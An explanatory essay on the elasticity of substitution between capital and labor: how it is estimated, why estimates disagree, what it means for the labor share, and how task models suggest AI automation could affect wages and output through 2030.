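# The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and what it implies for AI

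## What the elasticity measures and why it is hard to estimate

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor measures how readily producers can use capital in place of labor. Economists write it as σ (sigma) and define it as the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor when the wage rises by one percent relative to the cost of capital. Capital here means the durable things people use to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and software, and its cost is roughly what a firm would pay to rent them. Labor is the work people do for pay, usually counted in hours.

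The elasticity matters because it is linked to how income is divided. The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* (Stewart and Li) reports that in the Canadian business sector from 1961 to 2012, labor took about 61% of income on average and capital about 37%; the small remainder was extra profit. Whether accumulating more capital raises or lowers the labor share depends on whether σ is above or below one, and economists still disagree about that. The elasticity also matters in work on AI. The central question in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

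John Hicks introduced the elasticity in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to study how a change in the supply of capital or labor alters the division of income between them. Joan Robinson independently reached an equivalent measure a year later by studying firms, and the plain reading given above is of her version. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019) recount in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* that the two measures agree as long as there are only two inputs, markets are competitive, and doubling both inputs doubles output.

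### Why one is the dividing line

Suppose the wage rises by 10% relative to the cost of capital. If σ is 0.5, firms raise capital per worker by about 5%. Labor is now 10% more expensive relative to capital, but firms use only about 5% less of it per unit of capital, so the wage bill grows relative to capital's income. If σ is 2, firms raise capital per worker by about 20%, and the wage bill shrinks relative to capital's income. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) gives the general rule that each 1% rise in the relative wage changes the ratio of capital income to labor income by σ − 1 percent.

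Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. The labels are a bit misleading, because firms can still swap gross complements for each other to some degree, but not readily enough to stop the scarcer input from taking a larger share of income.

The same logic applies when capital accumulates, because more capital per worker makes capital cheaper relative to labor. If capital and labor are gross complements, the return on each machine falls so far that capital's share of income shrinks, even though there are more machines. If they are gross substitutes, the return falls less and capital's share grows.

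### The CES production function

Most work on σ uses the CES production function, a formula for output in which the elasticity of substitution is the same at every mix of inputs (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Kenneth Arrow and colleagues developed it in 1961. The version that matters here has a separate productivity term for each input:

Y = [δ(AK)^p + (1 − δ)(BL)^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

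Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and δ is a weight between zero and one. A is the productivity of capital, so doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the number of machines. B is the corresponding productivity of labor. AK is "effective capital" and BL is "effective labor". The exponent p is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one, and positive when σ is above one.

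The formula includes three familiar cases. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, where a second truck adds nothing without a second driver. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which capital's share of income stays at δ regardless of the quantities of capital and labor. As σ goes to infinity, capital and labor become perfect substitutes, and output is a weighted sum of the two. If σ is one or less, production stops when either input is missing, but if σ is above one, production can continue with capital alone. This difference is why σ matters so much in theories of long-run growth.

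To get from output to incomes, assume competitive markets, so that each input earns its marginal product (what one more unit of it adds to output). Write r for the rental cost of capital and w for the wage. Differentiating the formula with respect to K and multiplying by K gives capital's total income, and the same steps for L give labor's:

rK = δ(AK)^p × Y^(1 − p)

wL = (1 − δ)(BL)^p × Y^(1 − p)

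Dividing one by the other removes Y:

rK/wL = [δ/(1 − δ)] × (AK/BL)^p

So the ratio of capital income to labor income varies with effective capital per effective worker, raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For small changes in capital, the size of σ hardly seems worth arguing about. For large ones it is decisive. Start from a capital share of 40%, which means 67 cents of capital income for every dollar of labor income, and let effective capital per effective worker rise tenfold:

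| σ | Exponent (σ − 1)/σ | Capital income per dollar of labor income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | $0.07 | 6% |
| 1 | 0 | $0.67 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | $1.06 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.5 | $2.11 | 68% |

Even with perfect substitutes, where the exponent is one, the capital share would be 87%, not 100%.

### Biased technical change

A and B enter the income formula only as a ratio, so technical progress that raises both at the same rate does not change the shares. Economists call such progress neutral, and they call progress biased if it raises the effective quantity of one input more than the other.

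The effect of biased progress on the shares again depends on σ, and progress that augments labor can lower labor's share. Take σ = 0.5 and the same starting capital share of 40%, and suppose a new technology doubles every worker's productivity but leaves machines unchanged. Effective capital per effective worker halves and the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labor income doubles and the capital share rises to 57%. Total pay still rises slightly because output grows a lot. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, describe the reverse case, in which progress that augments capital raises demand for labor more than demand for capital when the two are gross complements.

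### Why shares and quantities do not settle σ

Nobody observes A and B directly, and this is where estimation runs into trouble.

Suppose capital per worker rises by 50% over a few decades and the capital share goes from 35% to 40%. Capital income per dollar of labor income then rises from 54 cents to 67 cents, or 24%. If technical change was neutral, these two increases determine σ. The exponent that turns 1.5 into 1.24 is about 0.53, which corresponds to a σ of about 2.1, so capital and labor look like strong gross substitutes.

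Suppose instead that labor's productivity term grew by a factor of 2.07 relative to capital's over the same decades. Effective capital per effective worker then fell by 27%, even though every worker had more machinery. With σ = 0.6 the exponent is −0.67, so a 27% fall raises the income ratio by the same 24%. This fits just as well, but now capital and labor are gross complements. A σ of 1.25 also works if capital's productivity term nearly doubled relative to labor's. About the only value the example excludes is one, because shares cannot change in a Cobb-Douglas economy with a fixed δ.

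Prices don't resolve this ambiguity. The wage must have risen by 21% relative to the cost of capital in this economy, but that figure is calculated from the shares and quantities we already have. Researchers often derive real prices in a similar way. Knoblach and Stöckl note that statisticians seldom report a rental rate for capital, so researchers calculate it from the income left over after wages.

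Data on output don't help either. For any σ other than one, we can find values of A and B for each year that make the CES formula fit perfectly. If output per worker also rose by 50% in the example, a σ of 2.1 implies that both productivity terms rose by 29%, while a σ of 0.6 implies that labor's rose by 69% and capital's fell by 18%.

A fall in the productivity of capital sounds odd, but that alone isn't enough reason to reject the lower σ. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, reports that Pol Antràs (2004) estimated a fall of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points a year in capital's productivity term in the postwar United States. Another team estimated a rise of about 0.4 points a year, mainly because it used a different price series for capital goods.

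The problem extends beyond the CES formula. In *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved that a production function with any elasticity could have generated the complete history of everything observable in a single economy's markets. Economists call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind would not solve it, because estimating the elasticity requires knowing how technology changed or finding changes in wages or capital costs that had nothing to do with technology.

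### Assuming a path for technology

For a long time, researchers usually avoided this problem by assuming that technical change was neutral. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) describes a large literature that estimated σ this way. Under that assumption, any change in the factor shares has to be explained by σ. If the shares stayed flat while capital per worker kept growing, the estimate is pushed toward one, as León-Ledesma and colleagues show. This probably contributed a good deal to Ernst Berndt's influential 1976 estimate of about one for US manufacturing. For more than 25 years, according to Knoblach and Stöckl, that estimate was the main justification for using Cobb-Douglas.

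A less drastic approach lets technology be biased but assumes that the bias follows a smooth trend. Rearranging the income formula and taking logarithms gives an equation that a researcher can estimate from yearly data:

ln(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1) ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A/B)

If A/B changes by a steady percentage each year, the last term is a straight line over time. The researcher replaces it with a time trend and estimates σ from how incomes respond when the relative wage departs from its long-run path.

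Raval ran this regression on US manufacturing data from 1970 to 2010 under different assumptions about the bias of technical change. The estimate of σ was an apparently precise 1.9 with no bias, 0.56 with a constant bias, and 0.69 with a bias whose pace could change over time. Changing only this assumption moved the estimated relationship between capital and labor from gross substitutes to gross complements.

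However, the lower estimates have weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from 0.05 to 1.07, so it includes one. A time trend accounts for most of the movement in the relative wage, which leaves little variation for estimating the elasticity. The remaining variation is mostly short-run, and since firms need time to replace equipment, the regression may capture a short-run elasticity that is lower than the long-run one. The method also assumes that deviations of technology from its trend are unrelated to those of the relative wage, which is hard to check.

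The assumed productivity trend also has to be right. Researchers often assume that labor's productivity grows while capital's stays fixed. León-Ledesma and colleagues find that if capital's productivity was in fact growing too, the estimate will generally be too high when the true σ is below one and too low when it is above.

### Estimating several equations at once

Some researchers try to get more information from the same yearly data by estimating the production function together with the two conditions that link the wage and the cost of capital to marginal products, using the same σ in all three equations. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested this approach on artificial data generated with a σ they had chosen. Joint estimation recovered σ more accurately than single equations did, especially with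 "normalization", which means measuring every variable relative to a baseline point. After normalization, the weight δ is the capital share at that point.

The extra equations help, but they can't determine σ on their own. If A and B could take any value each year, all three equations would fit at every σ, for the reason given above. Researchers narrow σ down by assuming that each productivity term follows a smooth curve, typically a flexible one that lets growth speed up or slow down. They also have to assume that firms choose their inputs to maximize profit and that any markup of prices over costs behaves in a simple way.

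Whether that is enough depends on the dataset. Researchers had reported encouraging results for the United States and the euro area. Stewart and Li then applied the method to Canadian accounts, which looked better suited to it because a single agency had built them using consistent definitions. They found several separate peaks in the fit and could not cleanly separate substitution from biased technical change. They concluded that the impossibility theorem was "manifested in our findings, not overcome by them."

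### Comparing places instead of years

The remaining option is to compare plants in different places instead of using yearly totals. Wages differ a good deal between American cities, and the differences last for decades. If plants in high-wage cities use more capital per worker than similar plants in low-wage cities, the size of the gap gives an estimate of σ. Because the wage differences persist, this estimate should be close to the long-run value. The method requires no assumption about how technology changes over time.

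This approach instead assumes that local wages are unrelated to the labor productivity terms of the plants located there. That assumption could fail if, for example, high-wage cities attract plants whose workers are unusually productive, because the comparison would again mix the effects of wages and technology. Raval partly guards against this with additional estimates that use only the wage differences caused by shocks to local demand. Other researchers compare firms that face different rental costs of capital, and they must similarly assume that those costs are unrelated to changes in each firm's capital productivity.

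I find the geographic assumption easier to believe than a smooth trend in technology,

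## Estimates from countries, plants and pooled studies

Economists can also compare whole countries, and much of the case for a σ above one rests on one such comparison, which Karabarbounis and Neiman made in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013). They collected labor shares for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012, using corporate-sector data where they could to avoid guessing how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Worldwide, the corporate labor share fell from about 64% to 59%, while the price of investment goods, such as machines and software, fell by about 25% relative to the price of consumption goods.

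If σ is above one, the labor share should fall most in the countries where investment goods became cheaper fastest. Karabarbounis and Neiman calculated one long-run trend per country for each variable and fitted this line, where s is the labor share:

[s/(1 − s)] × (% change in s) = constant + (σ − 1) × (% change in the relative price of investment goods)

The price of investment goods stands in for the rental cost of capital, which few countries record. The constant absorbs whatever affected all countries alike, so the global fall in the labor share does not itself raise the estimate. The slope was about 0.25, which implies a σ of 1.25 (90% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.38). Other combinations of data gave values from 1.17 to 1.49.

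The claim that cheaper investment goods explain about half of the fall comes from a simple calculation. The non-labor share averaged roughly 38%, and 38% × 0.25 × 25% is about 2.4 percentage points, out of a total fall of five. Karabarbounis and Neiman think rising markups of prices over costs may account for most of the rest. Allowing for markups or for changes in workers' skills barely changed their estimate of the elasticity, and a rough correction for capital-augmenting technology lowered it only to 1.20. But when they used the labor share of the whole economy instead of the corporate sector, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

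### A re-estimate from the same data

The price of investment goods is a good stand-in for the rental cost of capital only if the return that savers require stays constant. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, point out that this return changes while an economy is still adjusting. In the standard growth model, savers require a high return when their consumption is growing quickly. After capital goods get cheaper, consumption growth picks up and then gradually slows, and the required return falls as it slows. The rental cost therefore continues to fall after prices have leveled off. A researcher who looks only at prices during this period sees the labor share fall while prices barely change, and infers a σ too far above one.

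Glover and Short first reproduced the original estimates, which averaged 1.26 across four combinations of data. Adding consumption growth, with the same countries and weights, cut the average to about 1.11. Switching to a more standard estimator that does not discount outliers cut it to 1.07. Including countries with at least ten years of data, instead of fifteen, cut it to 0.97. At that value, cheaper investment goods would have raised the labor share slightly. Even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, about 1.03, cheaper investment goods would explain only 6% of the fall in the labor share.

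The choice of countries matters about as much as the theory. When Glover and Short kept the original method, without consumption growth, and only lowered the minimum years of data per country from fifteen to ten, the average was 1.01. A result that depends on this cutoff is not very robust. But countries with short records tend to have worse data, and errors in measured prices pull this kind of estimate toward one, whether the true value is above or below it. The country data therefore give little support to 1.25, but they don't show that σ is well below one either.

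Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, still favors a high elasticity and cites a newer estimate of about 1.4 by Joachim Hubmer, who compared American goods with different exposure to falling investment prices. Part of the argument is about what data on individual firms can show, which matters for the factory estimates below.

### Piketty's inference and the net elasticity

The economist Thomas Piketty used a different method to reach a σ above one in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). In rich countries, both the value of capital relative to annual income and capital's share of income rose in recent decades. If technology did not change the shares by itself, each 1% rise in the capital-income ratio changes the capital share by 1 − 1/σ percent. If the ratio doubles while the capital share rises from 24% to 30%, σ is about 1.5, within Piketty's range of 1.3 to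 1.6. Piketty expected slower growth to raise the ratio further, and capital's share with it.

The most important objection in Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) is about depreciation, the wear of capital. Piketty measured income after subtracting depreciation, whereas nearly all published estimates of σ use output before subtracting it. The capital-labor elasticity for output after depreciation, called the net elasticity, is lower than the ordinary, gross one.

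To see why, write F for gross output, K for capital, R for the gross return on a unit of capital and d for the depreciation rate. Assume that capital and output have the same price. The gross elasticity is the percentage rise in K/F that goes with a 1% fall in R. Two things change in the net version:

- The net return is R − d. Since d is fixed, a 1% fall in R is a fall of R/(R − d) percent in the net return.
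- Net output is F − dK. A 1% rise in K/F is a rise of F/(F − dK) percent in the ratio of capital to net output.

Dividing the second change by the first gives

net elasticity = σ × [F/(F − dK)] × [(R − d)/R]

Multiply the top and bottom of the last bracket by K and rearrange, and this becomes

net elasticity = σ × (net capital share ÷ gross capital share)

In an economy with capital worth three years of gross output, 5% depreciation and a gross capital share of 35%, depreciation uses up 15% of gross output. Capital owners keep 20% of gross output, and net output is 85% of it, so the net capital share is 23.5%. Multiplying a gross elasticity of 1.25 by the ratio of the net share to the gross share, 0.67, gives a net elasticity of 0.84. Saving more would therefore lower capital's share of net output, even though the gross elasticity is above 1. For the net share to rise, the gross elasticity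 would have to exceed about 1.49.

Rognlie calculates that the ratio of net to gross elasticity was about 0.74 for the United States in 2013. Piketty's net range of 1.3 to 1.6 would then require a gross elasticity of roughly 1.8 to 2.2. Only five of the 31 sources in Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey put the gross elasticity above one, and two remain above one after conversion to net elasticity.

The same arithmetic also undercuts Piketty's prediction that slower growth will widen the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate. Rognlie shows that, starting from a return of 7.5% and growth of 2.5%, the gap widens only if the net elasticity is above 3. Below that, the extra capital lowers the return by more than growth has fallen.

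### Asset prices and housing

The value of capital can also rise when its quantity does not. Suppose housing becomes 10% more expensive to rent and people respond by using 6% less of it. Spending on housing rises by about 3%, and houses are probably worth more as well. Someone who reads the higher value as more capital will conclude that capital accumulated and earned a larger share. In fact it became scarcer, and its income rose because people could not easily do without it, as happens when an elasticity is below one.

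The postwar data look a lot like this. Rognlie finds that housing's contribution to the net capital share in the G7 countries rose from about 3% of private income to 9% between 1948 and 2010, while the contribution of everything else fell from 23% to 20%. Outside housing, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then partly recovered. The measured value of capital did not follow the same path, though it should have if accumulation had driven the recovery. This is hard to reconcile with Piketty's explanation, and also with Karabarbounis and Neiman's, because equipment, the kind of capital whose price fell most clearly, contributed less to corporate income in the later decades.

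### When the depreciation argument does not apply

Karabarbounis and Neiman answered the depreciation argument directly. The conversion above assumes that extra saving drives accumulation by pushing down the interest rate. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, work through the case in which capital goods get cheaper instead. The rental cost of a machine is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. If only the price falls, the part that pays the owner and the part that covers wear shrink by the same percentage. The net and gross capital shares then always move in the same direction, and the conversion is

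net elasticity − 1 = (net labor share ÷ gross labor share) × (σ − 1)

In the example economy, the labor share is 65% gross and 76.5% net. The results under the two causes are quite different:

| Gross elasticity | Net, if saving lowers the interest rate | Net, if capital goods get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

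So the reply is correct for the cause that Karabarbounis and Neiman propose, and Rognlie accepts the algebra. It does not support Piketty's argument, which depends on saving. It also holds only if the interest rate and the average depreciation rate stay constant or move in proportion. In practice, interest rates have fallen, and firms have shifted toward software and computers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly. In the American corporate sector, the labor share has fallen by 4.7 percentage points since 1975 before subtracting depreciation, but by only 2.6 points after subtracting it. For the average country in Karabarbounis and Neiman's data, the two falls were about the same size.

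### Building the elasticity up from factories

Oberfield and Raval start from individual factories. When wages rise, each plant can replace some workers with machines. Customers can also switch to the products of plants that use less labor, since those plants have to raise their prices less. The second channel makes the economy as a whole more flexible than any one plant. In simplified form,

aggregate σ = (1 − h) × (elasticity within plants) + h × (elasticity of shifts between plants)

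The weight h measures how much plants differ in their capital shares. If all plants have the same mix of capital and labor, h is zero, and switching between them doesn't change the overall mix. If some plants use only machines and others only workers, h is one.

To estimate the elasticity within plants, Oberfield and Raval combined the US Census of Manufactures, which covers well over 100,000 factories, with local wages adjusted for workers' education and experience. Some of their estimates use only the wage differences caused by nationwide growth in industries outside manufacturing. When such an industry expands nationally, wages rise most in the areas where it is already large, so local factories have to pay more for reasons unrelated to their own machinery. Oberfield and Raval used the gap between plants' revenues and costs to infer how readily customers switch between suppliers.

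Plants differ less than one might expect, with h around 0.1. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 within plants and 2 between them, the total is 0.65. Oberfield and Raval's estimates for US manufacturing range from 0.5 to 0.7. They conclude that faster capital accumulation cannot explain the fall in manufacturing's labor share, because at these elasticities it would have raised that share.

Karabarbounis objects that wages tend to rise with labor productivity, a familiar problem when comparing places. Even if the use of outside industries does not fully solve this, the remaining error pushes the estimate toward one. Suppose the percentage gap in productivity between high-wage and low-wage cities is half the percentage gap in wages. Then the wage gap adjusted for productivity is half the measured gap, and the estimate lands halfway between σ and one. The estimate falls on the wrong side of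 one only if the productivity gap exceeds the wage gap. To turn a true σ of 1.25 into an estimate of 0.5, the productivity gap would have to be three times the wage gap, which is hard to believe.

Karabarbounis's other objection is stronger. An industry might have one firm that uses only workers and another that uses only machines, with neither able to substitute one for the other. If machines improve and customers see the two firms' products as close substitutes, the machine firm takes over the market and the labor share falls. In Oberfield and Raval's formula, this is the case where h is one. American factories in their data were far from this case, but the data cover only factories that existed. New firms may enter with far more capital-intensive methods, and demand may move across industries or borders.

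Manufacturing is only about 14% of the American economy. An estimate for factories does not cover hospitals, shops, offices or housing, and it may not apply to other countries. Oberfield and Raval found a higher elasticity for India than for the United States.

### What happens when researchers pool the estimates

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis of σ. It pools 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and examines why they differ. Their plain average is 0.9, close enough to one to make Cobb-Douglas look reasonable. Correcting for publication bias and some choices of method reduces the estimate to 0.3.

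Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are more likely to report some results than others. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who finds one will probably change the model or drop the result. An estimate that is too high by the same amount may look plausible. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the estimates have a standard error of 1. If researchers discard every negative estimate, the remaining ones average about 1.0. With a standard error of 0.1, almost no estimates would be negative, and the average would stay at 0.5.

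This makes the bias detectable. Without it, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. If they lie mostly on the high side, the low ones probably went unpublished. The basic test fits a line relating each estimate to its standard error. A rising line indicates bias toward high values, and its value at a standard error of zero predicts what a perfectly precise study would find. Gechert and colleagues also used methods that do not assume a straight line. They conclude that publication bias accounts for at least half of the drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

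Two choices of method account for much of the remaining variation in estimates. Studies that compare countries report higher elasticities, and so do studies that leave out the condition linking the cost of capital to its marginal product. The second pattern fits poorly with Karabarbounis's suggestion that low estimates come from relying on wages, because including the cost of capital tends to lower σ in the pooled data.

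The 0.3 figure still warrants some caution. It is the predicted result of a study that makes the choices Gechert and colleagues consider best, and other economists would choose differently. More precise studies may also differ from less precise ones in what they measure, for instance if short-run elasticities are both lower and easier to estimate. Averaging cannot remove a flaw that most of the original studies share.

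Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the United States and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy at a less extreme 0.45 to 0.87. The choice of equation and the treatment of technical change explain much of the disagreement among the studies. Their range fits the factory evidence better than 0.3 does. A long-run σ between 0.5 and 0.9 seems the best guess for the recent past, at least in the United States.

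### Why the labor share could fall anyway

If σ is below one, something other than capital accumulation must have reduced the labor share. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, found that the published explanations together account for many times the actual decline.

Automation is one possible explanation for the decline in the labor share. If machines take over tasks that only people could do before, the labor share can fall at any value of σ. Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible cause of the decline, though not everyone agrees.

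Market power can lower labor's share of income without changing how firms produce. If wages are 65% of a firm's costs, labor receives 62% of its income when the firm charges 5% above cost, and less than 57% when the firm charges 15% above cost. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated that American markups rose from about 20% to 60% in forty years. Karabarbounis accepts that markups rose but finds this increase implausible, because under constant returns to scale a 60% markup implies that pure profit takes 38% of income. With labor taking around 60%, almost nothing would remain to pay for capital. A related explanation is the growth of dominant firms, which tend to have low labor shares and so lower the average as they grow, even if no firm changes its own mix of inputs.

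Trade can reduce the labor share in rich countries if they import labor-intensive goods and specialize in capital-intensive ones. But trade alone should have raised the labor share in poorer countries, and it fell in China, India and Mexico too. Weaker bargaining power doesn't explain every decline either. The share of employees with the right to bargain collectively has fallen by about 7 percentage points in the average OECD country since the early 2000s, but the labor share also fell in countries such as Austria and Belgium, where coverage stayed high.

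The size of the decline in labor's share of income depends on what economists count. Karabarbounis estimates that the American share fell by about 6.5 percentage points from 1946 to 2022 on one standard measure. Leaving out housing reduces the fall to 4.5 points, while assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees raises it to 9.3.

Together, the explanations account for more than the whole fall, partly because they overlap. Better machines may help large firms most, and those firms may then gain market share and raise their markups. Economists who separately measure the machines, the concentration of sales and the markups can therefore each explain much of the same fall.

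## How AI could change the labor share and wages

Automation can lower the labor share at any value of σ because it changes which tasks machines can do, whereas capital accumulation only adds machines. Economists usually study automation with a task model. Joseph Zeira proposed an early version in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it further in 2018. In this model, production requires many tasks. Workers can do all of them and machines can do only some, but they can fully replace workers in those.

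How much AI hurts or helps workers depends partly on the task elasticity, which measures how easily more output of one task makes up for less of another. In most economic models of AI, this elasticity is below one. For example, a hospital that doubles its scans can't treat twice as many patients if its surgeons have no more time than before.

### A worked example

Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, and suppose machines and workers are equally productive in those tasks. If capital is plentiful enough, firms use only machines in the automated tasks and spread them evenly, so each task gets K/b units of capital. Each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labor. With a task elasticity of 0.5, the version of the model in Trammell and Korinek gives

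Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

The labor share is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of the two. With one unit of labor, this produces the following results:

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Labor share | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.20 | 80% | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 4 | 4.71 | 42% | 1.99 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 12 | 7.64 | 69% | 5.26 | 0.20 |
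| 80% | 4 | 5.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 12 | 13.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Going from 50% to 70% automation raises output by almost half but cuts the wage by 22%. The wage falls because the same workers are concentrated in fewer tasks, which makes what they produce less scarce. The same machines are spread across more tasks, so the return on capital more than quadruples, which gives people a strong reason to build more machines. If they triple the capital stock, labor becomes the bottleneck again and the wage rises to about twice its original level. The labor share also recovers, but only to 69%.

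### Why past estimates of σ may mislead

As long as the set of automated tasks doesn't change, σ in this example equals the task elasticity, 0.5. But suppose an economist sees only the first and third rows of the table, between which capital per worker triples and the capital share rises from 20% to 31%. If the economist assumes neutral technical change, they will estimate σ at about 2.2.

In the CES formula, automation looks like a rise in labor's productivity term and a fall in capital's. In the example, labor's term rises from 4 to about 11 and capital's falls from 4 to about 2, although no machine has become worse at any task. This may partly explain why some estimates for the postwar United States show capital's productivity falling.

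If firms can choose which tasks to automate, even a perfect estimate of σ would be higher than the task elasticity. Workers may still do some tasks only because the machines that could do them are slightly too expensive. When the wage rises relative to the cost of capital, firms automate those tasks too, so capital per worker rises by more than the task elasticity alone would imply. How much higher σ is depends on how many tasks are close to being worth automating.

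Trammell and Korinek describe a more extreme case, in which firms can use capital either to equip workers or to build robots that replace them. At first robots cost too much for firms to build any, so σ is exactly one. As the economy grows and wages rise, robots eventually become profitable, and from then on capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. Data from before this switch would not show that it was coming. If equipment earns a third of income, the switch comes when capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot that can do one worker's job, or $500,000 if the robot costs $1 million.

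Low estimates of σ are therefore good evidence about what more capital does when machines can do roughly what they do today, but much weaker evidence about what happens when machines can do most of what people do.

### A smaller share can still mean a higher wage

The labor share and the wage often move in opposite directions. If capital and labor are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output (constant returns to scale), more capital never lowers the average wage, even when σ is above one.

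More capital raises wages because capital has diminishing returns. The owner of a new machine earns what it adds to output, but the machine also slightly lowers the return on all existing machines. Since capital and labor together earn all of output, the income that the owners of existing machines lose goes to workers. The only exception is when capital and labor are perfect substitutes, in which case the return on existing machines doesn't fall and the wage stays the same.

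For example, the tenfold rise in capital per worker that cuts the labor share from 60% to 32% at σ = 2 also raises output enough to increase the wage by 87%. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, total pay for existing workers rises, though wages can fall in the occupations where immigrants have a comparative advantage.

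### How wages can fall

That result assumes that capital grows while technology stays the same. A new technology can also give capital a better use than equipping workers. Suppose investors can buy either tools for workers or robots that produce goods by themselves. When robots improve, investors move money out of tools until both uses earn the same return, and workers become less productive because they have fewer tools. If capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling the robots' efficiency lowers the wage by 29%. Workers' own productivity would have to grow at least half as fast as that of robots to keep the wage from falling.

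Wages can also fall if production needs a scarce third input. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI capital as separate from ordinary physical capital. More AI capital lowers the labor share if the elasticity between AI capital and labor is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if that elasticity is above about 3. At the paper's baseline elasticity of 2, with physical capital and hours of work held fixed, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, while the labor share falls by about 1%.

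The threshold of 3 is one divided by physical capital's share of income, 33%. Trammell and Korinek get the same kind of threshold when the scarce input is land or other natural resources. Those earn less than 5% of income, so the elasticity would have to exceed 20 before more capital lowered wages. The lower threshold applies while AI spreads faster than factories and power plants can expand. Over several decades people can build more of those, so the higher threshold is more relevant, unless natural resources become a much larger part of the economy.

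Finally, automation can advance faster than capital accumulates. In the table, raising the automated share to 80% without adding capital leaves the wage at 1.00, less than half its original level. Beyond that point, there isn't enough capital to do all the tasks that machines could do. Some workers then do the same tasks as machines, so a worker earns no more than an equivalent amount of capital.

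Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a full model of this race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs for them and let the limit of what machines can handle rise steadily. The results depend mainly on how many very hard tasks there are:

- If some tasks always remain out of reach and machines take over a constant fraction of the rest each year, wages keep growing at about the pace of the past century.
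- If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to ten times faster than in the first case, but wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and later recover as capital catches up.

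Once machines can do everything, no amount of saving can keep wages up, as the last row of the table shows. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but it would mean giving up a growing fraction of output.

How low wages would end up is much less certain. Trammell and Korinek point out that the wage under full automation depends on how productive workers are in absolute terms, which nobody can infer from today's data. Because of this identification problem, two versions of the model with a task elasticity of 0.5 can fit the same history perfectly and still predict final wages that differ by a factor of four.

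New kinds of work have softened the effect of automation in the past, and they might do so again. But people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities. If machines can match all of them, they can also do any new task people could do.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) quantify a version of this model for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the AI company Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute. The study sets the task elasticity at 0.5, a value that traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume an even lower value than 0.5. The study also assumes that a 1% rise in the rental cost of capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such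 as management, professional, sales and office work.

The scenarios are not forecasts, and the study gives them no probabilities. Changes in output and pay are relative to a 2030 without AI:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
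| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

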